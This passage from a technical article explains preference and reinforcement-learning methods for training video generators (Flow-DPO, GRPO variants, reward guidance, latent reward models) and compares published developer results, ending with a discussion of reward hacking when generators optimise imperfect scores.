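where $Z(y)$ depends only on the prompt. Both videos in a pair share a prompt, so the last term cancels in the difference between their rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves only the probabilities of the two videos under the generator and under its frozen reference copy.

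A video generator can't easily compute those probabilities. Versions of DPO for diffusion models use prediction errors instead, because a generator usually predicts more accurately on videos that it is likely to produce. Flow-DPO, which Liu and colleagues derived for rectified flow, uses the error in the velocity. For each video, let

$$\Delta = \lVert v - v_\theta(x_t, t, y)\rVert^2 - \lVert v - v_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t, t, y)\rVert^2$$

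This is negative if training has made the generator more accurate on that video than the reference model, and positive if it has made it less accurate. With $\Delta^w$ for the preferred video and $\Delta^l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Flow-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{2}\left(\Delta^w - \Delta^l\right)\right)\right]$$

In each training step, the software adds the same noise to both videos, has the generator and the reference model each predict a velocity for each video, and computes the errors of the four predictions. It then adjusts the generator so that its predictions move closer to the preferred video's velocity and further from the rejected video's velocity.

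At the start, the generator and the reference model are identical, so both differences are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 500, so the loss drops to 0.31 once $\Delta^w$ is 0.004 lower than $\Delta^l$. As in reward model training, pairs that are already well separated have little further effect. The team kept $\beta$ the same at every noise level because the version that follows directly from the derivation, in which $\beta$ varies with noise, led to reward hacking.

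Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two differences, it can fall even while the generator gets worse on the preferred video, as long as it gets worse on the rejected one faster. This may be one reason too much Flow-DPO training badly damaged the generator's output, even as particular scores improved. To limit the damage, Liu and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. They suggest future work could also keep training on high-quality videos during DPO.

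### Does DPO beat simpler training?

Liu and colleagues compared Flow-DPO with two methods that learn only by imitation. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on the preferred video from each pair and ignores the other. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) uses the ordinary velocity loss but gives videos with higher rewards more weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RWR}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(r(x_0, y)\right)\,\lVert v - v_\theta(x_t, t, y)\rVert^2\right]$$

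A desk lamp clip with a reward of 1.2 gets 2.2 times as much weight in training as one with a reward of 0.4. The generator still learns to imitate both clips, whereas Flow-DPO pushes the generator away from the worse clip.

All three methods started from the same internal 1-billion-parameter generator and weighted visual quality, motion quality and text alignment equally. The table shows how often each trained version scored higher than the original generator, so 50% means no change. The first three columns use prompts from the public collection VideoGen-Eval, and the last uses TA-Hard, a set of harder-to-follow prompts.

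| Method | Visual quality (%) | Motion quality (%) | Text alignment (%) | Text alignment, hard prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 61.3 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 57.8 |
| RWR | 59.1 | 69.7 | 48.4 | 55.7 |
| Flow-DPO | 91.0 | 81.0 | 68.3 | 73.2 |

Flow-DPO has the largest lead on visual quality and text alignment. On VideoGen-Eval, the imitation methods slightly reduced text alignment. Flow-DPO's advantage on motion is less certain. On the hard prompts, it won 71.4% of motion comparisons, compared with 76.1% for SFT and 78.9% for RWR. But these percentages are consistent with only about 71 prompts, so the gaps amount to a few videos.

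For this experiment, Liu and colleagues used their own reward model, VideoReward, both to replace the human labels on the training pairs and to judge all of these wins. They treated its score as the true goal so that they could compare how well each method raised it. The win rates therefore show that Flow-DPO is good at raising a given score, but they are weaker evidence that people would prefer the videos, since VideoReward's choices differ from those of human annotators on about a quarter of pairs with a clear winner.

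The automatic benchmark VBench is a more independent check, and it shows much more modest results. The total score rose from 83.19 to 83.41 with Flow-DPO and fell to about 82.3 with each of the other methods. Flow-DPO's gain came from the score for how well videos match their prompts, which rose from 78.46 to 80.26. The quality score fell slightly, from 84.37 to 84.19, although VideoReward had rated Flow-DPO's videos higher on visual quality in 93% of comparisons on VBench's prompts.

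Liu and colleagues also ran a human study on VideoGen-Eval. Two annotators compared videos that the Flow-DPO version and the original generator made from the same starting noise, and a third settled disagreements. The team reports that the study confirmed the improvement. The study did not include SFT or RWR, so the ranking of the three methods is based only on automatic scores. None of the tests scored physical plausibility separately.

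### Following the reward's gradient

A reward model is a neural network, so software can calculate how a slight change to any pixel value in the video would change its score. Reward-gradient training carries this information back through the reward model and the decoder to the generator's parameters.

The simplest version doesn't need a finished video. At noise level $t$, the generator's velocity already implies an estimate of the clean latent:

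$$\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta(x_t, t, y)$$

The decoder turns this estimate into frames, and the reward model scores them. If the noisy latent $x_t$ is held fixed, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, r = -\,t\left(\frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\hat{x}_0}\, r$$

The factor on the right shows how to change each number in the latent to raise the score. The factor in brackets converts those changes into changes to the generator's parameters. Training then moves the parameters a small step in that direction and repeats with another prompt.

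The reward model's gradient gives far more detailed feedback than a preference label, which records only whether a whole clip is better or worse than another. If the reward model responds to the light from the desk lamp, the gradient identifies the frames and positions where more light would raise the score. But the gradient gives feedback only on what the reward model can detect.

The estimate $\hat{x}_0$ is also vague at high noise levels. *Seedance 1.0* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) describes simulating the sampling process during training and predicting the clean video at a point where the reward model can judge it adequately.

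Another option is to run the sampler to the end and send the gradient back through its steps. Kandinsky Lab does something similar during distillation, but replaces the reward model with a network that distinguishes real videos from generated ones. The lab sends the gradient back through only the last five of ten steps, which gave comparable quality to using all ten and needed much less memory. Memory is a serious obstacle to this approach. Liu and colleagues note that a large decoder combined with a reward model built on a vision-language model exceeds the limits of ordinary GPU set-ups.

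Reward gradients also require a score that changes smoothly with the video. A person's verdict or a yes/no answer from a checklist has no gradient, but DPO and GRPO can use either.

### GRPO: reinforcing the best of a group

GRPO generates several videos for one prompt, scores them, and makes the better ones more likely. Unlike DPO on a fixed set of pairs, it works online, which means that the generator keeps producing new videos as it changes. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, give the formula for each video's advantage, the number that determines whether training reinforces or discourages it:

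$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of video $i$, and $G$ is the number of videos in the group. Suppose a generator makes four clips for the desk lamp prompt, with a mean reward of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.37.

| Clip | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The key turns and the lamp lights | 1.2 | +1.60 |
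| The lamp lights a second late | 0.6 | 0 |
| The lamp stays dark | 0.4 | −0.53 |
| The hand passes through the base | 0.2 | −1.07 |

Training makes the first clip more likely and the last two less likely. The second has no effect. Older reinforcement-learning methods train an extra network to predict the reward a video should get. GRPO uses the group's average instead.

Because each clip is compared only with others in its group, a bad clip can still get a positive advantage. If the lamp stays dark in all four clips, training reinforces whichever scores highest for some other reason, such as sharper lighting on the desk. Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify trivial differences, because four rewards ten times closer together would produce the same advantages. Kandinsky Lab reduces this magnification by using the standard deviation of the whole batch and never dividing by less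 than 0.1.

GRPO also limits how much it can learn from one group of videos. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability of video $i$ under the current generator divided by its probability under an earlier version. Training maximises the advantage $\hat{A}_i$ times the smaller of $\rho_i$ and $1+\epsilon$ when the advantage is positive, and times the larger of $\rho_i$ and $1-\epsilon$ when it is negative.

If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a clip with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once the generator has become 20% more likely to produce it. This prevents a few clips that scored well by chance from changing the generator too much at once.

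### Why the sampler needs randomness

The ratio $\rho_i$ causes a problem for flow models because their usual sampler is deterministic. Once it has drawn the starting noise, every later step is fixed, so no step has a probability that training could raise or lower. Different starting noise still gives different clips, but Liu, He and Li point out that deterministic sampling limits the variety within a group.

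Flow-GRPO, the first successful use of GRPO in visual generation, solves this by adding fresh noise to the steps. In simplified form, a step becomes

$$x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - \Delta t\, v_\theta(x_t, t, y) + \sigma_t \sqrt{\Delta t}\;\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. The full method also corrects the velocity, so that the added noise doesn't change the kind of videos the generator produces overall. Each step now follows a bell curve centred on the generator's prediction, and its log-probability is

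$$\log \pi_\theta = -\frac{\lVert x_{t-\Delta t} - (x_t - \Delta t\, v_\theta)\rVert^2}{2\,\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t} + \text{const}$$

If $\sigma_t = 0$, this expression would require division by zero. With some noise, training can shift the predicted velocity towards the random steps that led to the clip in which the lamp lights, and away from those that led to a hand passing through the base. In the basic method, every step in generating a clip gets the same advantage, whether or not it contributed to the result.

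Flow-GRPO raised the accuracy of text in generated images from 59% to 92%. This is a favourable case because software can compare the text with what the prompt asked for. Most physical events can't be checked so simply.

Added noise isn't the only solution. Kandinsky Lab uses a deterministic sampler and varies only the starting noise. It can do this because its update, adapted from a method called OmniNFT, needs no step probabilities. The lab adds noise to a finished video and has both the current generator and a slightly older copy predict the clean version. If $\hat{x}_0^{\text{old}}$ is the older copy's prediction and $x_0$ is the finished video, then, apart from some scaling and a small penalty, the loss moves the current generator's prediction towards

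$$\hat{x}_0^{\text{old}} + \frac{\hat{A}}{5}\left(x_0 - \hat{x}_0^{\text{old}}\right)$$

An advantage of 1.60 moves the target 32% of the way towards the video, and an advantage of −1.07 moves it 21% of the way in the opposite direction. The update therefore combines GRPO's groups with a DPO-like comparison of predictions.

### Steering without retraining

Reward guidance leaves the generator's parameters alone and changes the path of each video as the sampler produces it. Liu and colleagues replace the velocity $v$ with

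$$\tilde{v} = v - w\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,\nabla_{x_t} r(x_t, y)$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the guidance. The sampler moves against the velocity, so subtracting the reward's gradient pushes the latent towards a higher score. The factor $t/(1-t)$ is 9 at $t = 0.9$, 1 at $t = 0.5$ and about 0.1 at $t = 0.1$. The push is therefore multiplied most at the start, when the sampler is settling the main layout and motion. The first step, at $t = 1$, gets no guidance because the factor would be infinite.

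The reward model has to score half-finished, noisy latents, which VideoReward was not trained to do. Liu and colleagues built a second reward model from some early layers of a pretrained video generator. They added identical noise to both videos in each preference pair and assumed that the preference still held. Guiding motion with this model on the hard prompts improved the motion score assigned by VideoReward in 74.6% of cases. With a model trained only on clean latents, the figure was 38.6%, which is worse than no guidance. Estimating the clean video first and taking the gradient of its score produced videos with no meaningful content.

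A user can weight the goals differently for each video. The table shows how often the guided video scored higher than the unguided one for four sets of weights on visual quality (VQ), motion quality (MQ) and text alignment (TA).

| Weights, VQ : MQ : TA | Visual quality (%) | Motion quality (%) | Text alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 : 0 : 1 | 60.6 | 46.5 | 70.4 |
| 0.1 : 0.1 : 0.8 | 66.5 | 63.7 | 60.9 |
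| 0.1 : 0.1 : 0.6 | 68.9 | 67.6 | 53.3 |
| 0.5 : 0.5 : 0 | 86.4 | 93.2 | 26.7 |

Motion gets slightly worse when all the weight is on text alignment. When text alignment gets no weight, the guided videos score better on VideoReward for visual quality and motion, but in almost three quarters of cases they follow the prompt less well. The percentages in the first row all match fractions of 71, which appears to be the size of the hard prompt set, but those in the other rows don't, so the first row may come from different prompts. The trade-off is also clear in the other three rows.

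Guidance is useful for trying out a reward before training with it. However, it makes every video slower to produce because the sampler has to compute a new gradient at each step, whereas DPO and GRPO add computation only during training.

### What developers do

The *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* describes training a video generator with DPO on human ratings. The Step-Video Team took some prompts from its training data and had annotators write others that resembled real requests. The generator made several videos for each prompt, and annotators rated them. Three annotators then compared the generator before and after DPO on 300 new prompts, giving a point to the version they preferred or half a point to each if they had no preference. The DPO version got 55% of the points, a modest improvement.

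The gains from DPO levelled off once the generator could easily distinguish the preferred videos from the rejected ones. The Step-Video Team suspects that the labels had gone out of date. After several rounds of DPO, the generator rarely produced the distortions seen in the older training videos, so training on those pairs brought little further improvement. The team proposes a reward model that would score new videos during training and be updated regularly with new human labels. It adds that this approach still needs human labels early on and takes a long time to extend to general subjects.

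Tencent combined human labels with a reward model. According to the *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (Tencent Hunyuan Foundation Model Team, 2025), existing reward models could not reliably distinguish fine differences in motion quality, so the team began with DPO for text-to-video generation. It made several videos for each of roughly 10,000 prompts, and people compared them on motion, aesthetics and faithfulness to the prompt. The team reports that this greatly reduced motion artifacts. It then used online reinforcement learning, mainly to improve visual quality and prompt adherence. The sampler mixed deterministic and random steps, and the team also varied the starting noise and classifier-free guidance strength to get more varied groups.

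For videos that start from an image, the same team went straight to online reinforcement learning, using a reward model fine-tuned to score text alignment, image alignment, visual quality and motion. It reports particularly large gains in the realism of motion, which is in slight tension with the claim that reward models judge fine motion poorly. The team's explanation is that motion artifacts are more complex when the generator has only text to work from. It doesn't give a measured gain for either stage.

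ByteDance Seed found instead, in *Seedance 1.0*, that training the generator to maximise the combined output of three reward models directly was more efficient and effective than DPO, GRPO or PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method. One reward model scores prompt adherence and structural stability, another motion, and the third the aesthetics of individual frames. Annotators picked the best and worst videos on one quality at a time, but only if the best video was no worse on the other qualities. This condition makes training less likely to reward a flaw along with a strength.

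ByteDance Seed also alternated between training the generator and updating the reward models, which addresses the Step-Video Team's problem of labels becoming outdated. Its discussion of the method gives no numbers for the comparison with DPO, PPO and GRPO. Its graphs show all the reward scores rising during training, which is expected because training maximises those scores. ByteDance Seed did use DPO to train a separate language model that rewrites users' prompts, with pairs of correct and incorrect rewrites.

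*Kandinsky 6.0 Video* relies on automatic scores during reinforcement learning. Of its eight reward terms, three score the sound and three score how well the picture and sound match. The other two, HPSv3 and VideoAlign, score the picture alone. HPSv3 predicts human preferences between images and has a weight of 1.5. VideoAlign, the public release of Liu and colleagues' reward model, has a weight of 1. The three matching terms have a combined weight of 2.75 and also count towards the picture's advantage, so they make up more than half of the weight behind changes to the picture.

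The results reflect those priorities. On prompts that focus on speech, raters preferred the synchronisation of the reinforcement-learning version in 41% of comparisons and that of the SFT version in 17%. A speech recogniser's word error rate fell from 23.5% to 12.4%. The same recogniser supplied one of the rewards, which may make the improvement look larger than it is, but spoken words can at least be checked against a correct answer. The Step-Video Team identifies the lack of such tasks in video generation as a central difficulty, since reinforcement learning for language models has done well on mathematics and code, where answers are clearly right or wrong.

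ByteDance's later work gives less detail about feedback. *Seedance 2.0* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) mentions a study in which evaluators tried to tell the generator's videos from real ones. It says the results were used in its "aesthetic tuning process" but doesn't explain how that tuning worked. Seedance 2.5's strong results on PhyRubric-Bench therefore can't be credited to the method in *Seedance 1.0*.

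### Why the recipes are hard to compare

Developers disagree most clearly over whether reward models are good enough to train on. Tencent used human labels because it found existing reward models too weak on fine motion, while ByteDance Seed built a reward model for motion and maximised its score. Both could be right, since they used different reward models. ByteDance Seed's success with direct maximisation may have depended on its data and repeated updates, and a developer with a weaker reward model might do better with DPO.

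The generators, training data and tests also differ. Step-Video-T2V has 30 billion parameters and HunyuanVideo 1.5 has 8.3 billion, and each team started preference training from its own fine-tuned model. A generator with many obvious faults has more room to improve. A 55% share of points from human raters, a rising reward curve and a lower word error rate also measure different things.

Even when a company compares several methods on its own generator, the results can mislead if it tunes one method more carefully than the others. The Step-Video Team found that DPO learned very slowly with the large $\beta$ and tiny learning rate used in earlier work on images, and much faster after the team lowered $\beta$ and raised the learning rate. A developer that tested DPO only with the original settings could have concluded that it was a poor method.

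A fair comparison would use the same generator, reward model and amount of compute for every method, and have people judge the results. Liu and colleagues came closest, but they used a small generator and did not test reward-gradient training or GRPO.

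## Why does the size of a video make feedback hard to use?

A preference label or reward score applies to a whole clip, but the fault behind it may take up a small area for a fraction of a second. Training then also changes parts of the video that were fine, and it needs many examples to isolate the fault, each of which requires generating another full video. Following the reward's gradient gives more precise feedback, but it can take more memory than a GPU has.

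### Counting one clip

The longest clips in the *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* have 204 frames of 544 by 992 pixels. The autoencoder shrinks them by a factor of 8 in time and 16 in both height and width.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Colour values | 204 × 544 × 992 × 3 | 330 million |
| Latent positions | 26 × 34 × 62 | 54,808 |
| Latent values, with 16 per position | 54,808 × 16 | 877,000 |

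Comparable generators usually use 16 values per latent position. The report doesn't give Step-Video's number, but if it were 64, each clip would have 3.5 million values. Many generators also group latent positions into larger tokens. The Step-Video Team presents its stronger compression as an alternative to this grouping, so each position should be one token, for a total of about 55,000 tokens per clip.

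An annotator who picks the first clip, the second clip or a tie supplies at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes/no question. Liu and colleagues' 182,000 preference pairs have three such labels each, so together the labels contain at most

$$182{,}000 \times 3 \times \log_2 3 \approx 865{,}000 \text{ bits} \approx 108 \text{ kilobytes}$$

At one byte per colour value, a single uncompressed Step-Video clip takes up 330 megabytes, about 3,000 times as much.

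This comparison overstates the problem because the generator has already learned from pretraining what lamps and hands look like. Feedback only has to make some of the generator's possible clips more likely than others, not specify every value. If one in eight desk lamp clips is right, picking it out takes three bits at any resolution.

The effects of a little feedback can also carry over to new cases. The Step-Video Team found that fine-tuning on a small set of carefully labelled videos greatly improved quality, and that the style and amount of motion in those videos carried over to many other prompts. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025) describes a 13.6-billion-parameter generator that received reward training only on text prompts. Its developers report that clips starting from an image or existing footage also improved.

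The feedback's lack of detail is therefore a bigger problem than the amount of information. The Step-Video Team points out that only a few of a clip's 100 million pixels may be wrong, but the feedback is often a single number.

### One score for 55,000 tokens

Credit assignment means working out which part of a video caused its label or score. Suppose the desk lamp lights correctly, but a fingertip briefly passes through the key. If the fault covers four by four latent positions in three latent frames, it affects 48 tokens, or less than 0.1% of the clip. Ordinary DPO applies the same label, and ordinary GRPO the same advantage, to all 54,808 tokens.

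*TeleBoost* (2026) gives the example of a beautifully shot clip in which a hand collapses three seconds in. A low score doesn't indicate that the hand was the problem, so training may also suppress the good background and lighting.

Over many examples, these side effects partly cancel out. If good lighting is equally common in winning and losing clips, training doesn't consistently push the model toward or away from it. Collapsed hands are more common in losing clips, so training tends to discourage them. Whole-clip labels can therefore work if there are enough of them.

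Penalties on harmless features that often accompany faults, such as a lot of movement, don't cancel out across videos. The bias toward static videos is therefore partly a failure of credit assignment.

### Labelling one second at a time

DenseDPO, a method from Wu and colleagues at Snap, collects feedback on short segments of a video. Annotators can compare the third second of two clips only if the same thing is happening in both, so the team makes both clips from the same noised real video. A mix of 75% noise and 25% video was enough to preserve the path of the movement, because the generator then skips the early denoising steps that normally determine the motion.

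These matched pairs weren't enough by themselves. With one label per pair, the generator kept its motion but did worse than ordinary DPO on visual quality and text alignment, because such similar pairs offer less variety. Labelling short segments closed that gap with a third of the labelled data. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\sum_{f=1}^{F} l_f\left(\Delta_f^{A}-\Delta_f^{B}\right)\right)\right]$$

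Here $l_f$ is +1 if clip A is better in segment $f$ and −1 if clip B is. As in Flow-DPO, $\Delta_f$ is the generator's prediction error minus the reference model's, but computed for segment $f$ alone. If A has better hands in the first two seconds and B in the last three, the generator learns from A's opening and B's ending.

Shorter segments also make automatic labelling easier. Existing vision-language models were poor at choosing between five-second clips but did well on short segments, and training on GPT's segment labels worked almost as well as training on human ones.

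The labels still don't show which object in the frame was wrong. If a lamp lights in the real video, it will probably light in both copies in the matched pair, so annotators rarely compare a clip that shows the physical effect with one that doesn't. DenseDPO is therefore probably better at correcting distorted details than missing effects.

### Using the judge to locate the fault

*Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) narrows feedback in space as well as time, without collecting more labels. Its method, TVRL, breaks each prompt into five yes/no questions, such as whether the lamp is lit. The generator makes four clips, and a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, assigns a probability to the right answer to each question for each clip. The average log-probability is the clip's reward, which GRPO converts into an advantage as usual.

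The software then calculates how strongly a small change in each part of the video would affect the answer to a question. For the lit lamp, the area around the bulb should matter most. These sensitivities become weights:

$$w_g = \frac{\left|\partial R/\partial x\right|_g}{\sum_{g'}\left|\partial R/\partial x\right|_{g'}}, \qquad \ell = \sum_g w_g\,u_g$$

In this simplified form, $R$ is the reward for one question, $x$ is the video, $g$ is a small part of it, and $u_g$ is the generator's average log-probability for that part. GRPO normally gives every part the same weight, but TVRL uses the weighted sum $\ell$. The advantage still determines whether training reinforces or discourages the clip, and the weights determine which parts get most of the change. The gradient stops at the video frames, so TVRL doesn't have to pass it back through the decoder and the generator.

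Wang and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo 1.5 this way and tested several methods of distributing the change. The scores come from VBench-2.0, an automatic benchmark.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 54.09 |
| Equal weights (ordinary GRPO) | 54.54 |
| Separate weight for each frame | 56.47 |
| Weights smoothed over 7 × 7 positions | 57.08 |
| Weights smoothed over 3 × 3 positions | 57.69 |
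| Weights for single positions, unsmoothed | 55.10 |
| Shuffled 3 × 3 weights | 53.70 |
| Weights from general image features | 55.48 |

TVRL gains 3.15 points over ordinary GRPO. Weighting whole frames accounts for 1.93 of those points, so more than half of the benefit comes from choosing the right moments. Finer weights help until they become too noisy. Shuffling the weights lowers the score below the original generator's, which suggests that where the weights fall matters, although shuffling also changes how concentrated they are.

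TVRL scored 8.63 points higher than ordinary GRPO on physics and 5.68 points higher on creativity, but barely differed on controllability. Eight annotators preferred TVRL in 36.3% of comparisons and ordinary GRPO in 23.3%, and called the rest ties. They judged only how well the videos matched their prompts, so only automatic scores support the large gain in physics.

The weights show which regions the judge's answer is sensitive to, but the fault isn't always in those regions. For example, if the prompt asks for fireflies and the clip has none, no region contains the mistake. The five questions also share a single advantage value, so when a clip scores better overall than its group, training also reinforces the region linked to a question it failed.

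The method also depends heavily on the judge. With the smallest Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters) as the judge, training made the generator worse, lowering its score to 51.85. Changing the judge changes both the rewards and the weights, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two caused the drop.

### GRPO as a search by random noise

Credit also has to be divided among the denoising steps that produced a clip. The LongCat Team explains the difficulty by treating GRPO as a search by random noise. After some rescaling, its training signal amounts to an estimate of the reward's gradient:

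$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial v} \approx -\frac{3}{2}\,\hat{A}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $v$ is the predicted velocity, $\hat{A}$ is the clip's advantage and $\varepsilon$ is the random noise the sampler added to a step. This noise makes one random change to each clip. Training adjusts the prediction so that the sampler goes further in the direction of that change if the clip scores above its group's average, and the other way if it scores below. The minus sign is there because the sampler moves against the velocity.

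The size of a video makes this search inefficient. The noise contains a separate random number for every latent value, which comes to nearly a million for the Step-Video clip with 16 values per position. Four clips try only four random directions in a space with that many dimensions, so the estimate is very rough and training has to average it over many prompts.

If the sampler adds noise at every step, the final score can't show which step's noise helped. LongCat's developers give all the clips in a group the same starting noise and add further noise at only one step, chosen from the first six of 16. Any differences in score within the group must come from the noise at that step. This solves the problem for denoising steps, but every object and moment in the clip still receives the same credit.

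The developers also correct an imbalance between steps. Without the rescaling, the size of each update is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta t\,(1-t)}{t}}$$

For steps of equal length, a late update at noise level 0.1 is nine times as large as an early one at 0.9. Without a correction, the late steps, which refine details, would have far more influence than the early steps, which shape the motion. LongCat's developers divide out this factor and report more stable training. Their main evaluations compare the finished generator with competing models, so they don't show how much GRPO improved it.

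### The cost of many full videos

Each LongCat update uses four clips for each of 64 prompts, so 500 updates use 128,000 clips. A 93-frame clip at 480p takes 341.5 seconds to generate on one H800 GPU with 50 sampling steps. Training uses 16 steps, which should take about 109 seconds. At that rate, one GPU would take about 160 days to generate all the clips. The true figure is higher because some clips are 720p and take about four times as long.

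Training time includes model updates as well as generation. In *SPOTLIGHT*, Lai, An and colleagues (2026) timed GRPO on a 20-billion-parameter image generator and found that generating samples and updating the model each took about half the time. If the same were true for video, the LongCat run would take roughly twice as long as the generation alone.

Choosing the starting noise more carefully can reduce the cost. The generator learns more from the best and worst samples in a large group than from several average ones, but finding those extremes requires generating extra samples. Lai and colleagues found that different starting noises rank in nearly the same order under the generator from the previous update as under the current one. The search can therefore run on cheap GPUs that would otherwise sit idle while the main ones update the model. Their system reached the same target score up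 to four times faster than competing systems, but they tested it only on images.

### Random noise can spoil the clips

GRPO needs random differences between clips, but too much noise makes them jitter. The reward model then scores damage from the noise along with the quality of the generator. Zheng, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation*, trace part of the excess to an approximation. The proper noise strength changes continuously as the noise level falls, but Flow-GRPO holds it constant within each step. Their method, SAGE-GRPO, adds up the correct amount over the whole step from noise level $t$ to a lower level $t'$:

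$$\Sigma = \eta^2\left[\log\frac{1-t'}{1-t} - (t-t')\right]$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the variance of the added noise and $\eta$ sets its overall strength. For a step from 0.95 to 0.90, the variance is 0.64η², about a third less than the 0.95η² in Flow-GRPO. For a step from 0.50 to 0.45, the reduction is only about 9%, so the correction matters most early in sampling.

SAGE-GRPO also limits how far the generator can move from its previous update and from a saved copy, which the software replaces with a newer one at regular intervals. A permanent penalty for moving away from the original generator would prevent larger improvements. But because the saved copy changes, the generator can still drift far from the original over a long training run.

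The results depend on how the reward is weighted. HunyuanVideo 1.5 scored 0.07 overall on the reward before training. With equal weights on visual quality, motion and text alignment, a rival method called CPS raised this to 0.63 and the best version of SAGE-GRPO raised it to 0.49. With half as much weight on visual quality and motion, SAGE-GRPO reached 0.81, the highest score under either weighting. A study with 29 people and 32 prompts used this second weighting. Participants preferred SAGE-GRPO's videos to those of CPS in 80% of comparisons for visual quality, 71% for motion and 68% for text alignment.

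Wang and colleagues ran a separate check on the same generator. Ordinary GRPO with SAGE-GRPO's sampler raised the VBench-2.0 score by only 0.45 points. With the samplers of Flow-GRPO and a similar method, DanceGRPO, the score fell by 0.30 and 3.25 points, respectively. In these tests, adding noise more carefully mainly kept the score from falling, and most of the improvement came from directing the feedback to the right parts of the video.

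### Scoring a video without decoding it

Reward-gradient training avoids the random search, but it normally sends the gradient back through the decoder. According to *Euphonium* (2026), this requires storing the decoder's intermediate results for the entire video, which is more than a typical training GPU can hold. For a Step-Video clip, a single full-resolution layer storing 128 two-byte numbers per pixel would take up about 28 gigabytes, so three such layers would fill an 80-gigabyte GPU.

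A latent reward model avoids the decoder by scoring the compressed video directly. *DOLLAR* (2024) trained small networks to predict the scores that existing reward models gave to the decoded pictures. The training took only 2,000 to 3,000 steps. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same approach and notes that it saves further memory because the gradient no longer has to pass back through all the sampling steps. But a network trained to imitate another reward model will also miss the errors that model fails to detect.

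*Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (2025) builds the reward model from a video generator, which can already process noisy latents, instead of from a small new network. Using a generator may be especially useful for physics, since Esmati and colleagues could tell possible events from impossible ones from a generator's inner layers but not from the latents alone.

A model of this kind can also score a clip before it is finished. *Through the PRISM* (2026) adds a small scoring network to a frozen generator. The network scores very noisy clips much more accurately than reward models that need decoded pictures, and is competitive with them on clean clips. A sampler can therefore start several clips and drop the lowest-scoring ones after a few steps. *Euphonium* uses the gradient of a latent reward to guide each step when generating clips for GRPO. According to the survey by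 Liu, He and Li, this made training converge 1.66 times faster.

A reward model needs labels to learn to score early steps, though, and a person can't judge a clip that is still mostly noise. *LatSearch* (2026) scores the finished video and uses a formula to divide that score among the earlier steps. The reward model therefore learns the formula's assumptions about which steps mattered. Its scores for half-finished clips may also be unreliable, so *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) predicts an uncertainty along with each score and uses it to weight the training signal.

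When gradients take less compute to calculate, it also becomes easier to optimise a flawed score. *CoRe* (2026) keeps updating its latent reward model during training, because a generator can learn to raise a fixed model's score without making better videos.

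## What goes wrong when a generator is trained to maximise an imperfect score?

A generator trained on an imperfect score improves whatever raises the score most easily, and qualities that the score measures badly or weights lightly can get worse. This is called reward hacking, and in video it can produce clips that ignore the prompt, barely move or flicker. A related problem with DPO is that it can make the preferred videos less likely along with the rejected ones. Developers have several remedies, but none fully solves the problem.

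### Better motion, worse prompt adherence

Liu and colleagues measured a clear case with the version of Flow-DPO that they rejected, in which the penalty coefficient depends on the noise level $t$:

$$\beta_t = \beta\,(1-t)^2$$

The table compares it with the constant version. For both, the team trained on the average of VideoReward's three scores. The win rates again come from VideoReward, on VideoGen-Eval prompts.

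| Penalty | Visual quality (%) | Motion quality (%) | Text alignment (%) | VBench quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 84.37 |
| Varies with noise | 88.4 | 91.2 | 28.1 | 81.52 |
| Constant | 91.0 | 81.0 | 68.3 | 84.19 |

With the varying penalty, motion improved in 91.2% of comparisons, but text alignment improved in only 28.1%. VideoReward's scores reflected that loss, but an average of three scores can still rise if two of them gain enough. The visual-quality result is more worrying, because VideoReward scored the trained generator's picture higher in 88.4% of comparisons while VBench's separate quality score fell by almost three points.

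The varying coefficient has 81% of its full value at a noise level of 0.1 but only 1% at 0.9. With the constant coefficient, a gap of 0.004 between the two videos' error differences brought the loss down to 0.31. With the varying coefficient and the same β, the gap must reach 0.4 at noise level 0.9 to give the same loss, so the generator can change far more there before the loss levels off. These high-noise steps come early in generation and settle a clip's layout and motion, so large changes to them could plausibly improve movement but make the clip follow the prompt less closely.

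Liu and colleagues therefore blame overfitting at high noise levels. But a small coefficient also weakens each pair's initial effect on training, so the formula alone doesn't show that overfitting is the cause. They also suggest that a varying coefficient trains the noise levels unevenly, which is harmful because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. A constant coefficient removes both problems, so its success doesn't show which one mattered.

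Another of their experiments shows that competition between rewards contributed to the decline in text alignment. When text alignment was the only goal, the version with the varying penalty improved it in 56.0% of comparisons on the same prompts, and the version with the constant penalty did so in 65.5%. The varying penalty made text alignment harder to learn, but text alignment got worse only when the other two rewards were present.

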